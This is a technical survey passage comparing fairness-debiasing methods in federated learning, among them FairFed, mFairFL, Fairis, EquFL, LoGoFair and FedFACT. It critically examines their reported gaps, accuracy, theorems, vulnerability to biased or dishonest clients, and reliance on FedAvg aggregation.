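Ezzeldin and colleagues trained logistic regression models and divided each dataset among clients at random, using a parameter $\alpha$ to set how evenly each group is spread. At $\alpha = 5000$ the clients have nearly identical data. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the split is extremely uneven, and in one example one of five clients received 29,839 of the 31,123 people in Adult's larger group. The table gives the equal opportunity gap, averaged over 20 runs. The sensitive attribute is sex for Adult and race for COMPAS.

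| Method | Adult, α = 0.1 | Adult, α = 0.5 | Adult, α = 5000 | COMPAS, α = 0.1 | COMPAS, α = 0.5 | COMPAS, α = 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.174 | −0.176 | −0.180 | −0.065 | −0.067 | −0.078 |
| Local reweighing | −0.065 | 0.017 | 0.014 | −0.062 | −0.067 | −0.077 |
| Global reweighing | −0.030 | 0.022 | 0.010 | −0.060 | −0.066 | −0.077 |
| FedFB | −0.019 | 0.015 | −0.012 | −0.062 | −0.063 | −0.072 |
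| FairFed with reweighing | −0.017 | 0.018 | 0.013 | −0.057 | −0.053 | −0.061 |
| FairFed with FairBatch | −0.020 | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.048 | −0.049 | −0.031 |

The best test of FairFed's weights is to compare local reweighing with and without them. On the Adult dataset, the weights helped only when the data was split very unevenly across clients, where they reduced the gap from −0.065 to −0.017. With more even splits, reweighing did about as well by itself. Even with the most uneven split, reweighing accounted for most of the improvement over FedAvg, and FedFB reached almost the same gap as FairFed. Accuracy was 83.0% with FairFed and 83.5% with FedAvg.

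On COMPAS, FairFed's weights improved on local reweighing at every level of heterogeneity, but by at most about 0.016. In the most uneven split, combining FairFed with fair linear representations gave the smallest gap, 0.037, and reversed the direction of the bias. Ezzeldin and colleagues claim improvements over FedAvg of 93% on Adult and 50% on COMPAS for this split, but the gaps they report imply 90% and 43%.

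In a separate test on Adult with $\alpha = 0.2$, raising $\beta$ brought the gap closer to zero but lowered accuracy, so $\beta$ gives users some control over the trade-off.

### US states and hospital staff

Random splits may not resemble the differences between actual institutions, so Ezzeldin and colleagues also used two datasets that divide naturally into clients. In one, the clients were the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, and the task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured the gap between white and non-white people. The share of white people ranged from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont.

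Local reweighing did slightly worse than plain FedAvg, with an equal opportunity gap of −0.066 compared with −0.062. FairFed with reweighing narrowed the gap to −0.050, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. This was the most realistic test, but it produced one of the smallest improvements, leaving about four fifths of FedAvg's gap.

The other study used data from wearable sensors to predict whether hospital workers in Los Angeles were more stressed than their own average. The three clients were day-shift nurses, night-shift nurses and nursing assistants, with 707, 609 and 244 records. With FedAvg, the equal opportunity gap between women and men was −0.199. Local reweighing reduced it to −0.064, and FairFed to 0.004.

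However, FairFed's near-zero gap means little because the model was barely useful. Its accuracy was 55.6%, and always predicting "not more stressed" would have been correct for about 53% of the records.

### Clients that lack a group

When a client has no local gap to compare with the global one, FairFed instead sets the client's distance to the difference between the model's accuracy on that client's data and its accuracy overall. If the model is 90% accurate at an all-male client and 84% accurate overall, the client's distance is 0.06, and the formula treats this like a difference of 0.06 in fairness. But accuracy at an all-male client doesn't measure how the model treats women.

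Ezzeldin and colleagues tested the fallback on Adult with two all-female and three all-male clients. FairFed reduced the equal opportunity gap by 27% compared with FedAvg, and global reweighing reduced it by 15%. Local reweighing has no effect at clients with only one group, so FairFed's improvement must have come entirely from the accuracy-based weights. This makes the improvement hard to generalise. In one example of the split, under 1%, 29% and 64% of people at the three all-male clients had high incomes. Shifting weight among such different clients can widen or narrow the gap, depending on which of them happen to have typical accuracy.

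FairFed also handles only one sensitive attribute with two values. With three racial groups, clients have no single signed gap to compare. With both sex and race, a client might be close to the global gap for one and far from it for the other, and the formula has no way to combine the two distances. The published tests cover only yes-or-no predictions.

An extension combines fairness and accuracy in each client's distance to make the model perform about equally well at all clients. The two aims conflicted. In the most uneven Adult split, putting 80% of the emphasis on accuracy lowered the standard deviation of accuracy between clients only from 0.064 to 0.062 but widened the equal opportunity gap from −0.017 to −0.058.

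### Adjusting updates that conflict

FairFed can change the weight of a client's update but not its direction. *Multi-Dimensional Fair Federated Learning* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces mFairFL, in which the server changes the updates themselves. mFairFL aims for fairness between groups and similar performance across clients.

The server penalizes group unfairness using a multiplier $\lambda$ for each group, which it raises as long as that group's gap from the whole population exceeds a chosen tolerance. In each round, every client sends its loss, a fairness measure for each group, and their gradients. The server combines these into one gradient per client that covers both prediction error and unfairness.

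It then looks for conflicts. Suppose a model has two parameters, client 1's data call for a change of (1, 0), and client 2's for (−1, 2). The plain average is (0, 1), so client 1 gets none of the change it needs. mFairFL measures the cosine of the angle between the two updates, here −0.45, and compares it with a target based on the clients' past similarity. The target starts at 0, which corresponds to a right angle. Because −0.45 is below the target, the server adds just enough of client 1's update to client 2's to reach a right angle:

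$$(-1, 2) + 1 \times (1, 0) = (0, 2)$$

The average is now (0.5, 1), which moves the model in client 1's direction too. The server can leave the updates of the highest-loss clients unchanged and adjust only those of better-served clients. It also uses the high-loss clients' updates last when making these comparisons, because Su and colleagues prove a tighter limit on how far the final average can conflict with updates used later. In their tests, reversing this order raised the demographic parity gap on Adult from 0.012 to 0.027.

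On the Adult data, split among five very different clients, mFairFL and FairFed had similar demographic parity gaps of 0.012 and 0.009, measured between each group and the whole population. mFairFL was more accurate, at 79.2% against 75.6%, and its score for unequal performance across clients was 0.036 against 0.244. FairFed's small gap is weak evidence of successful debiasing, because always predicting a low income would have no gap and be about as accurate. The Bank results have the same problem, since mFairFL was 84.4% accurate and a constant prediction would achieve 88%.

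Unlike FairFed, mFairFL was designed for any number of groups. A longer version of the paper, *Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning* (2023), tests it on Adult with both sex and three age groups. The demographic parity gaps were 0.010 and 0.009, but accuracy fell to 77.4%, again close to what a constant prediction would achieve.

Su and colleagues also state that mFairFL reaches the optimal model in a finite number of steps whenever the clients' objectives are smooth. Smoothness alone cannot guarantee this, because a smooth function can have many low points and training may settle in one that is not the lowest.

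The method requires more from clients than FairFed does. With two groups, each client sends three gradients instead of one. The server must also see each client's gradients separately, which rules out secure aggregation. Su and colleagues leave the privacy risks to future work.

### False reports and deliberately biased clients

All these methods rely on fairness figures that the server cannot check. In FairFed, a client could report a false contribution, claim a distance of zero, or multiply its model by a larger weight than the formula allows. Secure aggregation would hide all three from the server. FedFB and FedGFT are also vulnerable, because one false total can reverse the correction that every other client applies.

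A client can also do damage while reporting honestly. In fairness poisoning, it trains a model that treats groups as unequally as possible but remains accurate, so a server that checks only accuracy will not detect the attack. FairFed's weights offer limited protection because an attacker can aim for the global gap. If it matches that gap, its distance from it is zero and its weight rises. Trivedi and colleagues calculated an example with two honest clients whose gaps were 0.10 and 0.85. An attacker that matched the global gap in every round held all the weight after four rounds.

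In actual training, this attack was much weaker. The attacker can only match the honest clients' average gap, so if they are fair, it has to become fair too. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, the attacker's weight rose only from 0.342 to 0.349. Its model's equal opportunity gap was 0.145, compared with 0.696 when it tried to be as biased as possible.

Trivedi and colleagues propose a different rule, Fairis, which uses the size of each client's own gap instead of its distance from the global one:

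$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

Here $F_k$ is the absolute equal opportunity gap of client $k$'s newly trained model, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is a number slightly above 1. Suppose $\eta = 1.01$ and three clients have gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18. Their scores are 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83, so their weights are 0.09, 0.44 and 0.47. Because $\eta$ is greater than 1, every client keeps some weight.

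A client with a small weight could still move the global model a long way by sending an enormous update, so the server shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit $C$. Client $k$ can then move the model by at most $\omega_k C$ in a round. For the biased client in the example, this maximum is 0.09$C$, compared with 0.38$C$ for a perfectly fair client in its place. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the maximum always falls as a client's gap rises, if the other clients' gaps stay the same. One of them also checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker.

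Fairis was tested with one attacker among three clients. On Taiwan Credit, a dataset of credit card defaults, an attacker that lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy received a weight of 0.198, well below an equal share of 0.333. But on Adult, Fairis gave the attacker slightly more than an equal share in all but the strongest attack, because the honest clients' models were already so unfair that the attacker's looked fair by comparison.

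Reducing the attacker's weight also did not reliably protect the honest clients. Under the strongest attack, their average gap on Taiwan Credit was 0.409 with Fairis and 0.485 with FedAvg, but the two rules gave nearly the same result on German Credit and Adult. Without an attacker, Fairis was often less fair than FedAvg.

Another option is to exclude suspicious clients. In a five-client test, the server in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) gave four reliable clients a weight of 0.25 each and the unreliable one a weight of zero. This stops the client from doing further harm, but if a minority group's data are mostly at that client, the group also loses its influence on the model. Fairis avoids complete exclusion, but the attacker in its German Credit test kept a weight of only 0.005, which in practice differs little from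 exclusion.

Fairis still depends on clients reporting their gaps honestly, which Trivedi and colleagues call its sharpest limitation. A client that falsely reports a gap of zero gets the highest possible weight. A digital signature would prove who sent a figure but not that the figure is correct. To verify the figure, the server would need a cryptographic proof of the calculation or a way to recheck it on the client's data, and Fairis includes neither.

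Even if clients report their gaps accurately, every local gap can be zero while the global gap is large. Fairis would then treat all the clients as perfectly fair. FairFed would detect the global gap if it computed that gap from the clients' contributions, but every client's local gap would be equally far from it, so the weights would not change.

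## Correcting the global model directly, during or after training

The client weights in FairFed and Fairis cannot help if every client's update makes the model less fair. Other methods correct the global model itself. In EquFL, the server adds its own update during the second half of training. After training, post-processing methods change how the model's scores become decisions.

### EquFL: a fairness update from the server

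To work out a correction, the server needs data on which to compare groups, and in federated learning it has none. Yu and colleagues have the server make its own. During the first half of training, the server runs ordinary FedAvg and saves the global model in each round. It then builds 1,000 synthetic records, chosen so that training on them would move a model along the same path as the saved models. The technique comes from research on condensing large datasets into small ones, and it repeats four steps:

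1. The server picks two saved models at random, one earlier and one later.
2. Starting from the earlier model, it trains for a few steps on the current synthetic records.
3. It measures the squared distance between the parameters it reaches and those of the later saved model.
4. It adjusts the features and labels of the synthetic records slightly, in the direction that shrinks this distance.

Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and predicts $wx$ for a record with feature $x$ and label $y$. Its loss is $(wx-y)^2$ and its learning rate is 0.25. The saved models have $w = 0$ and $w = 0.5$. Starting from 0, one training step on a synthetic record with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.6$ reaches 0.3. If the server raises the label to 1, the step reaches 0.5.

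A record with $x = 2$ and $y = 0.5$ would work equally well. Matching more pairs of saved models narrows the choice of records, but the synthetic records only have to reproduce the effect of the clients' data on training, so they need not resemble real people.

In each later round, the clients train and send their updates as usual. The server combines them into $\bar g_t$ and adds its own update:

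$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big(\bar g_t + \gamma\, \nabla F(w_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and $F$ is a fairness loss that the server computes on the synthetic records. $F$ is a surrogate for the chosen fairness metric. For equalized odds with two groups, it is, up to a constant factor,

$$F(w) = \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \big|L_{0,y}(w) - L_{1,y}(w)\big|$$

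where $L_{a,y}$ is the model's average loss on synthetic records from group $a$ with label $y$. Suppose the average loss on records with a positive label is 0.9 for women and 0.5 for men, and on records with a negative label it is 0.3 for women and 0.4 for men. Then $F$ is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The correction pushes the model to fit the women with positive labels better and the men with positive labels worse. Part of any gain in fairness can therefore come from making the model less accurate for the group it serves better.

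The surrogates for other metrics are looser. For demographic parity, EquFL compares the groups' average losses over all labels, which measure errors rather than approvals. If 67% of men and 25% of women repaid their loans, a nearly perfect predictor would have almost no loss in either group, so $F$ would be close to zero even though the demographic parity gap would be about 0.42. For predictive parity, the surrogate compares people whose true label is positive, whereas the metric concerns people whose prediction is positive.

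Clients run plain FedAvg software and send nothing extra. The server needs only the combined update and past global models, so with FedAvg it can use secure aggregation. Storing the models and synthetic records took 1.56 MB for the census tasks described below and 450 MB for the largest image model. Total computing time was similar to FedAvg's.

### Results for EquFL

Yu and colleagues used four prediction tasks from US census data, each divided by state among 51 clients. They also used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with ten clients that each held only one or two of the ten classes. These images have no demographic groups, so the researchers treated odd and even classes as the two groups. They set $\gamma$ to 1 and trained a separate model for each fairness metric.

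| Dataset | Equalized odds gap, FedAvg | Equalized odds gap, EquFL | Demographic parity gap, FedAvg | Demographic parity gap, EquFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income-Sex | 0.061 | 0.034 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Employment-Sex | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Health-Sex | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Income-Race | 0.340 | 0.298 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| MNIST | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.989 | 0.734 | 0.300 | 0.133 |

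EquFL reduced both gaps on every dataset. The best census results were on Income-Sex, where the equalized odds gap fell by 45.1% (from 0.0611 to 0.0335) and the demographic parity gap by 71.5%. In their text, Yu and colleagues attribute these two reductions to Income-Race, but their table shows reductions of only 12.4% and 10.4% there. The mix-up matters because Income-Race, where EquFL made the smallest proportional improvement, was by far the least fair of the census tasks to begin with.

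The gains on Income-Sex also came with a drop in accuracy, from 74.9% under FedAvg to between 70.4% and 72.6%, depending on the metric. The model with the large improvement in demographic parity had the lowest accuracy. On Employment-Sex and Health-Sex, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The Health-Sex figures are slightly odd, because the four models were each trained for a different metric but all have an accuracy of exactly 81.70%.

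The CIFAR-10 results call for more caution. The equalized odds gap was still 0.734 out of a possible 1 after correction, and the same table lists an impossible gap of 1.05 for a baseline that adds random noise.

Further tests on Income-Sex varied how the server makes its synthetic data. The equalized odds gap was 0.034 when the server saved the models from the first 30 rounds, and 0.057 when it saved those from 30 random rounds. A model usually changes most at the start of training, so early rounds probably reveal more about the clients' data. Fairness improved sharply as the number of synthetic records rose to 1,000, and hardly at all beyond 1,500.

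Yu and colleagues report that the server's network has a different architecture from the clients' models, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. The matching procedure starts from a saved global model and compares parameters one by one, which normally requires identical architectures.

### What the two theorems cover

Yu and colleagues prove two theorems about EquFL, both for FedAvg only. The first limits how far the model's prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ can be from its lowest possible value $\mathcal{L}^*$ after $T$ rounds with the correction:

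$$\mathcal{L}(w_T) - \mathcal{L}^* \le \frac{C}{T+\varsigma}$$

where $C$ and $\varsigma$ are constants. They conclude that EquFL preserves accuracy.

The theorem requires both the learning rate and $\gamma$ to shrink in proportion to $1/t$, so the correction shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the server can move the model only a limited distance towards fairness. Ordinary training steps shrink only in proportion to $1/t$, and because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, they can eventually undo the correction. The theorem guarantees accuracy only because the model ends up at the same optimum as FedAvg, with the same fairness gap.

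In the experiments, however, $\gamma$ stayed at 1. Suppose the prediction loss is $(w-1)^2$ and the fairness loss is $w^2$. If the correction fades as the theorem requires, $w$ ends at 1, where the prediction loss is 0 and the fairness loss is 1. With $\gamma$ fixed at 1, $w$ ends at 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. The second case resembles the Income-Sex results, in which the model became fairer and less accurate.

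The second theorem shows that, starting from the same model, one EquFL step leads to a lower fairness loss on the clients' real data than one FedAvg step. It does not compare complete training runs. It also assumes that the fairness gradient on the synthetic data differs from the real one by less than $\epsilon$, and that the synthetic gradient is longer than $\epsilon$. Together, these assumptions ensure that the correction points in roughly the right direction. The theorem therefore assumes that synthetic data can provide such a direction, which is the main uncertainty about the method. To simplify the analysis, Yu and colleagues also assume that the server has its dataset before training begins.

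Both theorems also assume that the fairness loss is strongly convex, which allows only one minimum, but a sum of absolute differences generally isn't strongly convex. Suppose the average losses for two groups are $2w^2$ and $w^2+1$, which are both strongly convex. The fairness loss is then $|w^2-1|$, which is 0 at $w = -1$ and $w = 1$ and rises to 1 between them. It also has a sharp corner at each minimum, so it violates the theorems' assumption that the loss is smooth. The neural networks in the experiments depart even further from these conditions.

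### Group labels in synthetic data

The server can compare groups only if it knows which group each synthetic record belongs to. Yu and colleagues do not generate group labels separately, because the sensitive attribute is already one of the features. In the census tasks, the server would therefore adjust the column for sex like any other numeric column. The matching objective does not restrict those values to 0 or 1, so a record could end up with a value of 0.4, and the server would need a rule for assigning it to a group.

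The synthetic data may also misrepresent the link between group and outcome. The server tries to reproduce the training path, and it might do so with records in which sex and income are related quite differently than in the clients' data. If the synthetic women had higher incomes than the synthetic men, the correction could push the model in the wrong direction.

If developers leave the sensitive attribute out of the model's inputs, the synthetic records do not contain it either, and the server cannot compute the correction. The image tests avoid this problem because the sensitive attribute is whether an image's class is odd or even, which the class itself determines. In loan data, by contrast, whether a person repaid does not determine their sex or race.

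EquFL did better than random noise on every dataset, so the synthetic records probably carry some information about groups. Yu and colleagues do not report a direct check, which would measure the same model's fairness gap on the synthetic records and on the clients' real data.

### Different cutoffs for different groups

Post-processing avoids synthetic data by using clients' real records after training. The simplest version gives each group its own cutoff. Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the model's score is the probability that an applicant will repay:

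| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 40 |

With a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 60 men and 40 women, a demographic parity gap of 0.20. Lowering the women's cutoff to 0.4 adds 20 women and closes the gap. If the scores are accurate, 9 of these women will repay and 11 will default. Approving all 20 therefore produces 11 errors instead of the 9 from refusing them, so accuracy across the 200 applicants falls by one percentage point.

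Raising the men's cutoff to 0.6 would close the gap with the same loss of accuracy. The lender would then refuse 20 more men, 11 of whom would have repaid. The two options look identical in a table of accuracy and fairness, which doesn't show whether the lender closed the gap by approving more women or by refusing more men.

### LoGoFair

In a federation, a cutoff that closes the global gap can open a local one. *LoGoFair* sets cutoffs that depend on both a person's group and their client, with separate limits on the local and global gaps. For demographic parity, the cutoff for group $a$ at client $c$ is

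$$t_{a,c} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{2}\left(\frac{\lambda}{p_a} + \frac{\mu_c}{p_{a,c}}\right)$$

where $a$ is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, $p_a$ is the group's share of everyone in the federation, and $p_{a,c}$ is the share of everyone who belongs to that group and that client. All clients share $\lambda$, which controls the global gap, and each client has its own $\mu_c$ for its local gap. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix lacks the sign $a$, without which both groups' cutoffs would move the same way, but the sign follows from the paper's main theorem.)

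In the earlier example, bank 1 has 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, bank 2 has the reverse, and the model favours group A overall but neither group within each bank. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 raises group A's cutoff to 0.6 and lowers group B's to 0.4 at both banks. This narrows the global gap, but bank 1 now favours group B among its own applicants. Bank 1 can partly reverse the change by setting $\mu_1$ to −0.02, which gives cutoffs of 0.575 for group A and 0.50 for group B. Here too, the smaller group's cutoff moves further.

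The clients find these numbers together after training the model with FedAvg or another federated method. They first adjust its scores within each group, so that about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have a positive outcome. They also report how many people they have in each group, and secure aggregation can hide each client's counts by revealing only the totals. In each round, the server sends out the current $\lambda$. Each client updates its own $\mu_c$ on records it has set aside, works out how $\lambda$ should change, and returns only that change. For demographic parity, the change consists of two numbers, because the algorithm stores $\lambda$ as the difference between two non-negative parts. Results settled within ten rounds.

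The main theorem proves that these cutoffs give the most accurate decisions possible within the chosen limits if the scores are the true probabilities and vary continuously. Actual scores are only estimates, so the experiments show how well the guarantee holds in practice.

The experiments used five clients and three datasets: Adult, CelebA and ENEM, a large set of Brazilian college entrance exam results. The table shows demographic parity gaps for the most uneven split, with both limits set at 0.01. The local gap is the largest found at any one client.

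| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Largest local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FedAvg | 83.8% | 0.192 | 0.176 |
| Adult | FedFB | 81.6% | 0.117 | 0.077 |
| Adult | LoGoFair | 82.1% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ENEM | FedAvg | 72.7% | 0.203 | 0.195 |
| ENEM | FedFB | 70.9% | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| ENEM | LoGoFair | 71.1% | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 89.3% | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| CelebA | FedFB | 87.1% | 0.106 | 0.072 |
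| CelebA | LoGoFair | 87.1% | 0.031 | 0.030 |

LoGoFair had much smaller gaps than FedFB and was at least as accurate, although it has the advantage of using each person's group when it makes a decision. For equalized odds on Adult, with limits of 0.02, it cut the global gap from 0.141 to 0.035 and the largest local gap from 0.225 to 0.053, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

The measured gaps still exceeded the limits. On Adult, the largest local gap for demographic parity was almost five times its limit, and setting both limits to zero reduced it only from 0.049 to 0.044. A client sets its cutoffs on a limited sample, so cutoffs that balance the groups there will not balance them exactly among new people. The problem grew slightly on Adult and CelebA when the researchers divided the data among as many as 50 clients.

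### FedFACT

*FedFACT*, by some of the same researchers, extends this approach to decisions with more than two outcomes, where a single cutoff is not enough. One version works during training and the other works after it.

In the post-processing form, each client adjusts the model's probability for every outcome and picks the outcome with the highest adjusted value. For demographic parity, the adjustment adds an amount that depends on the person's group and client. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant probabilities of 0.40 for refusal, 0.25 for manual review and 0.35 for approval. If the correction adds 0.10 to approval for her group, approval rises to 0.45 and the lender picks it. With only two outcomes, the adjustment is equivalent to moving the cutoff. For example, adding 0.20 to approval lowers its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4.

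The clients and the server choose these amounts much as in LoGoFair. For demographic parity, the calculation uses predicted probabilities and group labels but no true outcomes, so a bank could include recent applicants whose loans are not yet due.

The training-time form builds the same correction into the loss. Ordinary training rewards a model only for the probability it gives to a record's true label, while FedFACT also gives some weight to other outcomes. In the two-outcome example, each woman's record would add 0.20 of weight to approval, even if she defaulted. Among women with a 45% chance of repaying, the average weight is then 0.65 for approval and 0.55 for refusal, so the model learns to approve them.

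After each round, the weights change according to how far the current models exceed the fairness limits. Each client also trains its own model and blends that model's predictions with the global model's, so clients have different decision rules.

Once the model is trained, this form does not need an applicant's group. The model therefore treats men and women with the same features alike, so it can favour women only as far as those features are related to sex.

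The experiments used two clients for COMPAS and five for each of the other datasets. The table shows the global demographic parity gap, with accuracy in brackets, when FedFACT limited both local and global gaps.

| Dataset | FedAvg | FedFACT during training | FedFACT after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.177 (84.5%) | 0.001 (82.0%) | 0.013 (82.7%) |
| COMPAS | 0.277 (69.7%) | 0.041 (61.2%) | 0.014 (67.3%) |
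| CelebA | 0.144 (89.1%) | 0.038 (86.2%) | 0.009 (87.1%) |
| ENEM | 0.216 (72.5%) | 0.049 (68.3%) | 0.006 (71.2%) |

Both forms also shrank the local gaps. On Adult, the largest fell from 0.231 to 0.040 with the training-time form and to 0.027 with post-processing. But on COMPAS, local gaps of 0.073 and 0.064 remained. The paper states that both limits were 0.01, but another of its tables lists identical figures for limits of zero.

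Post-processing was more accurate than the training-time form on all four datasets, and again when the researchers split the data differently, most likely because only post-processing uses each person's group. The difference of six percentage points on COMPAS is therefore at least partly due to the training-time form making decisions without the defendant's race, and does not show that correcting a model after training is better in general. Post-processing also does not change what the model has learned, so it cannot help if the model has failed to learn which features matter for a small group.

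### Adjusting the finished model at each client

LoGoFair and the post-processing form of FedFACT still require clients to coordinate after training. In *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, clients train a model with plain FedAvg, and each client then adjusts its own copy alone. For example, one hospital can correct for sex, another for age, and a third can leave the model as it is.

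The framework offers two ways to make the adjustment. One, a method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues for centralised models, changes some yes-or-no decisions at random. It uses four probabilities of a positive final decision, one for each combination of group and original decision. A client finds them by solving a linear program that minimises expected errors, subject to both groups having the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

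In the lending example that introduced the fairness metrics, the model approved 80% of men and 70% of women who would repay, and 30% of men and 10% of women who would default. The best solution for that lender is to refuse 5% of the men whom the model approved and approve 21% of the women whom it refused, all chosen at random. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 29%, but accuracy falls from 78.5% to 73.6%. Because the lender ignores scores when choosing, about 11 of the 14 additional women approved would default.

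The other way is for the client to fine-tune only the last layer of a neural network on its own data, with a fairness penalty. It freezes the earlier layers, which contain most of what the model learned from other clients.

The experiments used four clients and four datasets, including electrocardiograms (where the groups were patients over and under 60) and chest X-rays. The table gives the average local equalized odds gap for the most uneven split, with accuracy in brackets. For the medical datasets, the bracketed figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 50% for random guessing.

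| Dataset | FedAvg | Random changes to decisions | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.193 (84.7%) | 0.060 (82.1%) | Not applied |
| COMPAS | 0.418 (67.0%) | 0.088 (61.0%) | Not applied |
| Heart recordings | 0.342 (79.0%) | 0.044 (68.4%) | 0.299 (80.3%) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.061 (84.6%) | 0.039 (84.4%) | 0.037 (85.0%) |

Randomly changing decisions greatly reduced the gap on three datasets, but sometimes made predictions much less accurate. On COMPAS, one client's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 53.2%, close to chance. On the heart recordings, balanced accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points because the method deliberately gave some patients the wrong result. The paper warns that equal error rates may suit decisions about who receives scarce treatment but not diagnosis, and that its medical tests only show that the method can handle complex data.

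Fine-tuning made the model slightly better at reading heart recordings, probably because the last layer adapted to each client's patients, but it closed only about an eighth of the fairness gap. The chest X-ray model was already nearly fair, and FairFed achieved a smaller gap on it (0.031) than either adjustment did.

Adjusting a finished model takes little time. On the Adult dataset, training a model and then making random changes to it took about 30 seconds in total, the same as FedAvg alone, while FairFed took 78 seconds.

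A client still needs enough people in each group to estimate that group's error rates. A more uneven split of COMPAS left one client with no records for one combination of group and outcome, and the other three clients each had a combination with only one record. The researchers dropped that split because they could not measure fairness at some clients. This approach also leaves the global gap uncontrolled.

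### Decisions that depend on a person's group

All these methods use group labels to work out the correction, and most also need to know the group of every new person the model judges:

| Method | Needs the person's group for each decision? |
|---|---|
| EquFL | Yes, if the sensitive attribute is one of the model's inputs, as in the census tests |
| LoGoFair | Yes |
| FedFACT during training | No |
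| FedFACT after training | Yes |
| Random changes to decisions | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | Only if it is one of the model's inputs |

A lender that doesn't know an applicant's sex can't tell whether to apply the men's cutoff or the women's. In the example with separate cutoffs, suppose half the women decline to state their sex and the lender applies the ordinary cutoff of 0.5 to them. If these women have the same scores as the others, the lender approves 50 women instead of 60, and half of the original gap returns.

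Applicants near a cutoff also have a reason to misreport their group. A man with a score of 0.45 would get a loan by saying he was a woman, and the lender may have no way to check. With LoGoFair and FedFACT, the decision can also depend on which client the person goes to. In the two-bank example, bank 1, where the cutoff is 0.50, would refuse an applicant from group B with a score of 0.45, but bank 2 would accept the same applicant if its cutoff stayed at 0.40.

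## How far the methods depend on FedAvg

Adjusting a model after training works regardless of how the server combined the clients' updates. Many other debiasing methods may depend on this aggregation rule. Yu and colleagues compare five methods and classify FairFed, FedFB, local reweighing and fair linear representations as dependent on the rule, and only their own method, EquFL, as independent of it.

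FedAvg lets a single faulty or malicious client move the global model arbitrarily far, so a server can have good reason to use a robust aggregation rule that limits each client's influence. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates.

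### Three kinds of dependence

Some methods depend on FedAvg because they use averages or sums. FairFed, for example, sets the weights in an average, so replacing the average changes the method itself. Other methods run with any aggregation rule, but their proofs assume FedAvg. A third group has no such proofs, and researchers have tested these methods only with FedAvg.

The table gives each method's strongest dependence. Its one new entry, *PrivFairFL* (2022), either reweighs samples before training or finds a cutoff for each group afterwards. *PrivFairFL* uses multi-party computation, a form of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs.

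| Method | Strongest dependence | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| FairFed and Fairis | Built in | The result is a weighted average of the clients' models or updates |
| mFairFL | Built in | The server averages the adjusted gradients |
| FedFB and FedGFT | Built in | The server adds up contributions to the global gap in every round |
| AFed-GAN | Built in | The server averages the clients' generators |
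| Global reweighing | Built in, before training only | The server adds up counts by group and label |
| PrivFairFL | Built in, before or after training | Weights and cutoffs come from all clients' data together |
| LoGoFair | Built in, after training only | The server adds up changes to the shared part of the cutoffs |
| FedFACT | Built in, during or after training | The server combines clients' figures to set the corrections |
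| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | Proofs | The convergence result is for FedAvg |
| EquFL | Proofs | Both theorems are for FedAvg |
| AFed-G | Tests | The server uses each client's attribute classifier separately |
| Local reweighing, prejudice remover, FairBatch, fair linear representations, pFedFair | Tests | Clients change only their own training |
| Random changes to decisions, fine-tuning the last layer | Tests | Each client adjusts a finished model |
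| Ensemble of locally fair models | None | It averages predictions instead of parameters |

A method can need sums without needing the server to average the models. In FedFB, the server could add up the clients' contributions to the gap and still combine their models with the median. If the median weakened the correction, the measured gap would stay large and the server would keep adjusting the coefficients that every client uses. That might restore some of the correction, at least where other clients also hold data on the disadvantaged group. Zeng and colleagues built and tested FedFB only with model averaging, so this remains a guess.

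### Why a local method can run but stop working

Abay and colleagues disagree with Yu and colleagues about local methods, pointing out that a local fairness penalty does not change how the server aggregates updates, so the server can use Krum or the coordinate-wise median. The same is true of local reweighing.

Both views can be right. A client can reweigh its data whatever the server does next, but the effect on the global model depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose record $i$ has weight $W_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, and each client takes one gradient step using all its data. FedAvg then combines the clients' gradients as follows:

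$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} W_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta)\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The client sizes $n_k$ cancel, leaving the gradient of the reweighted loss over all clients' records. One round of FedAvg is therefore the same as one step of training on the pooled, reweighted data. With global reweighing, this matches centralised reweighing except for the noise in the counts. With local reweighing, each record keeps the weight its client assigned, so the pooled data may still be unbalanced, but every weight has its full effect.

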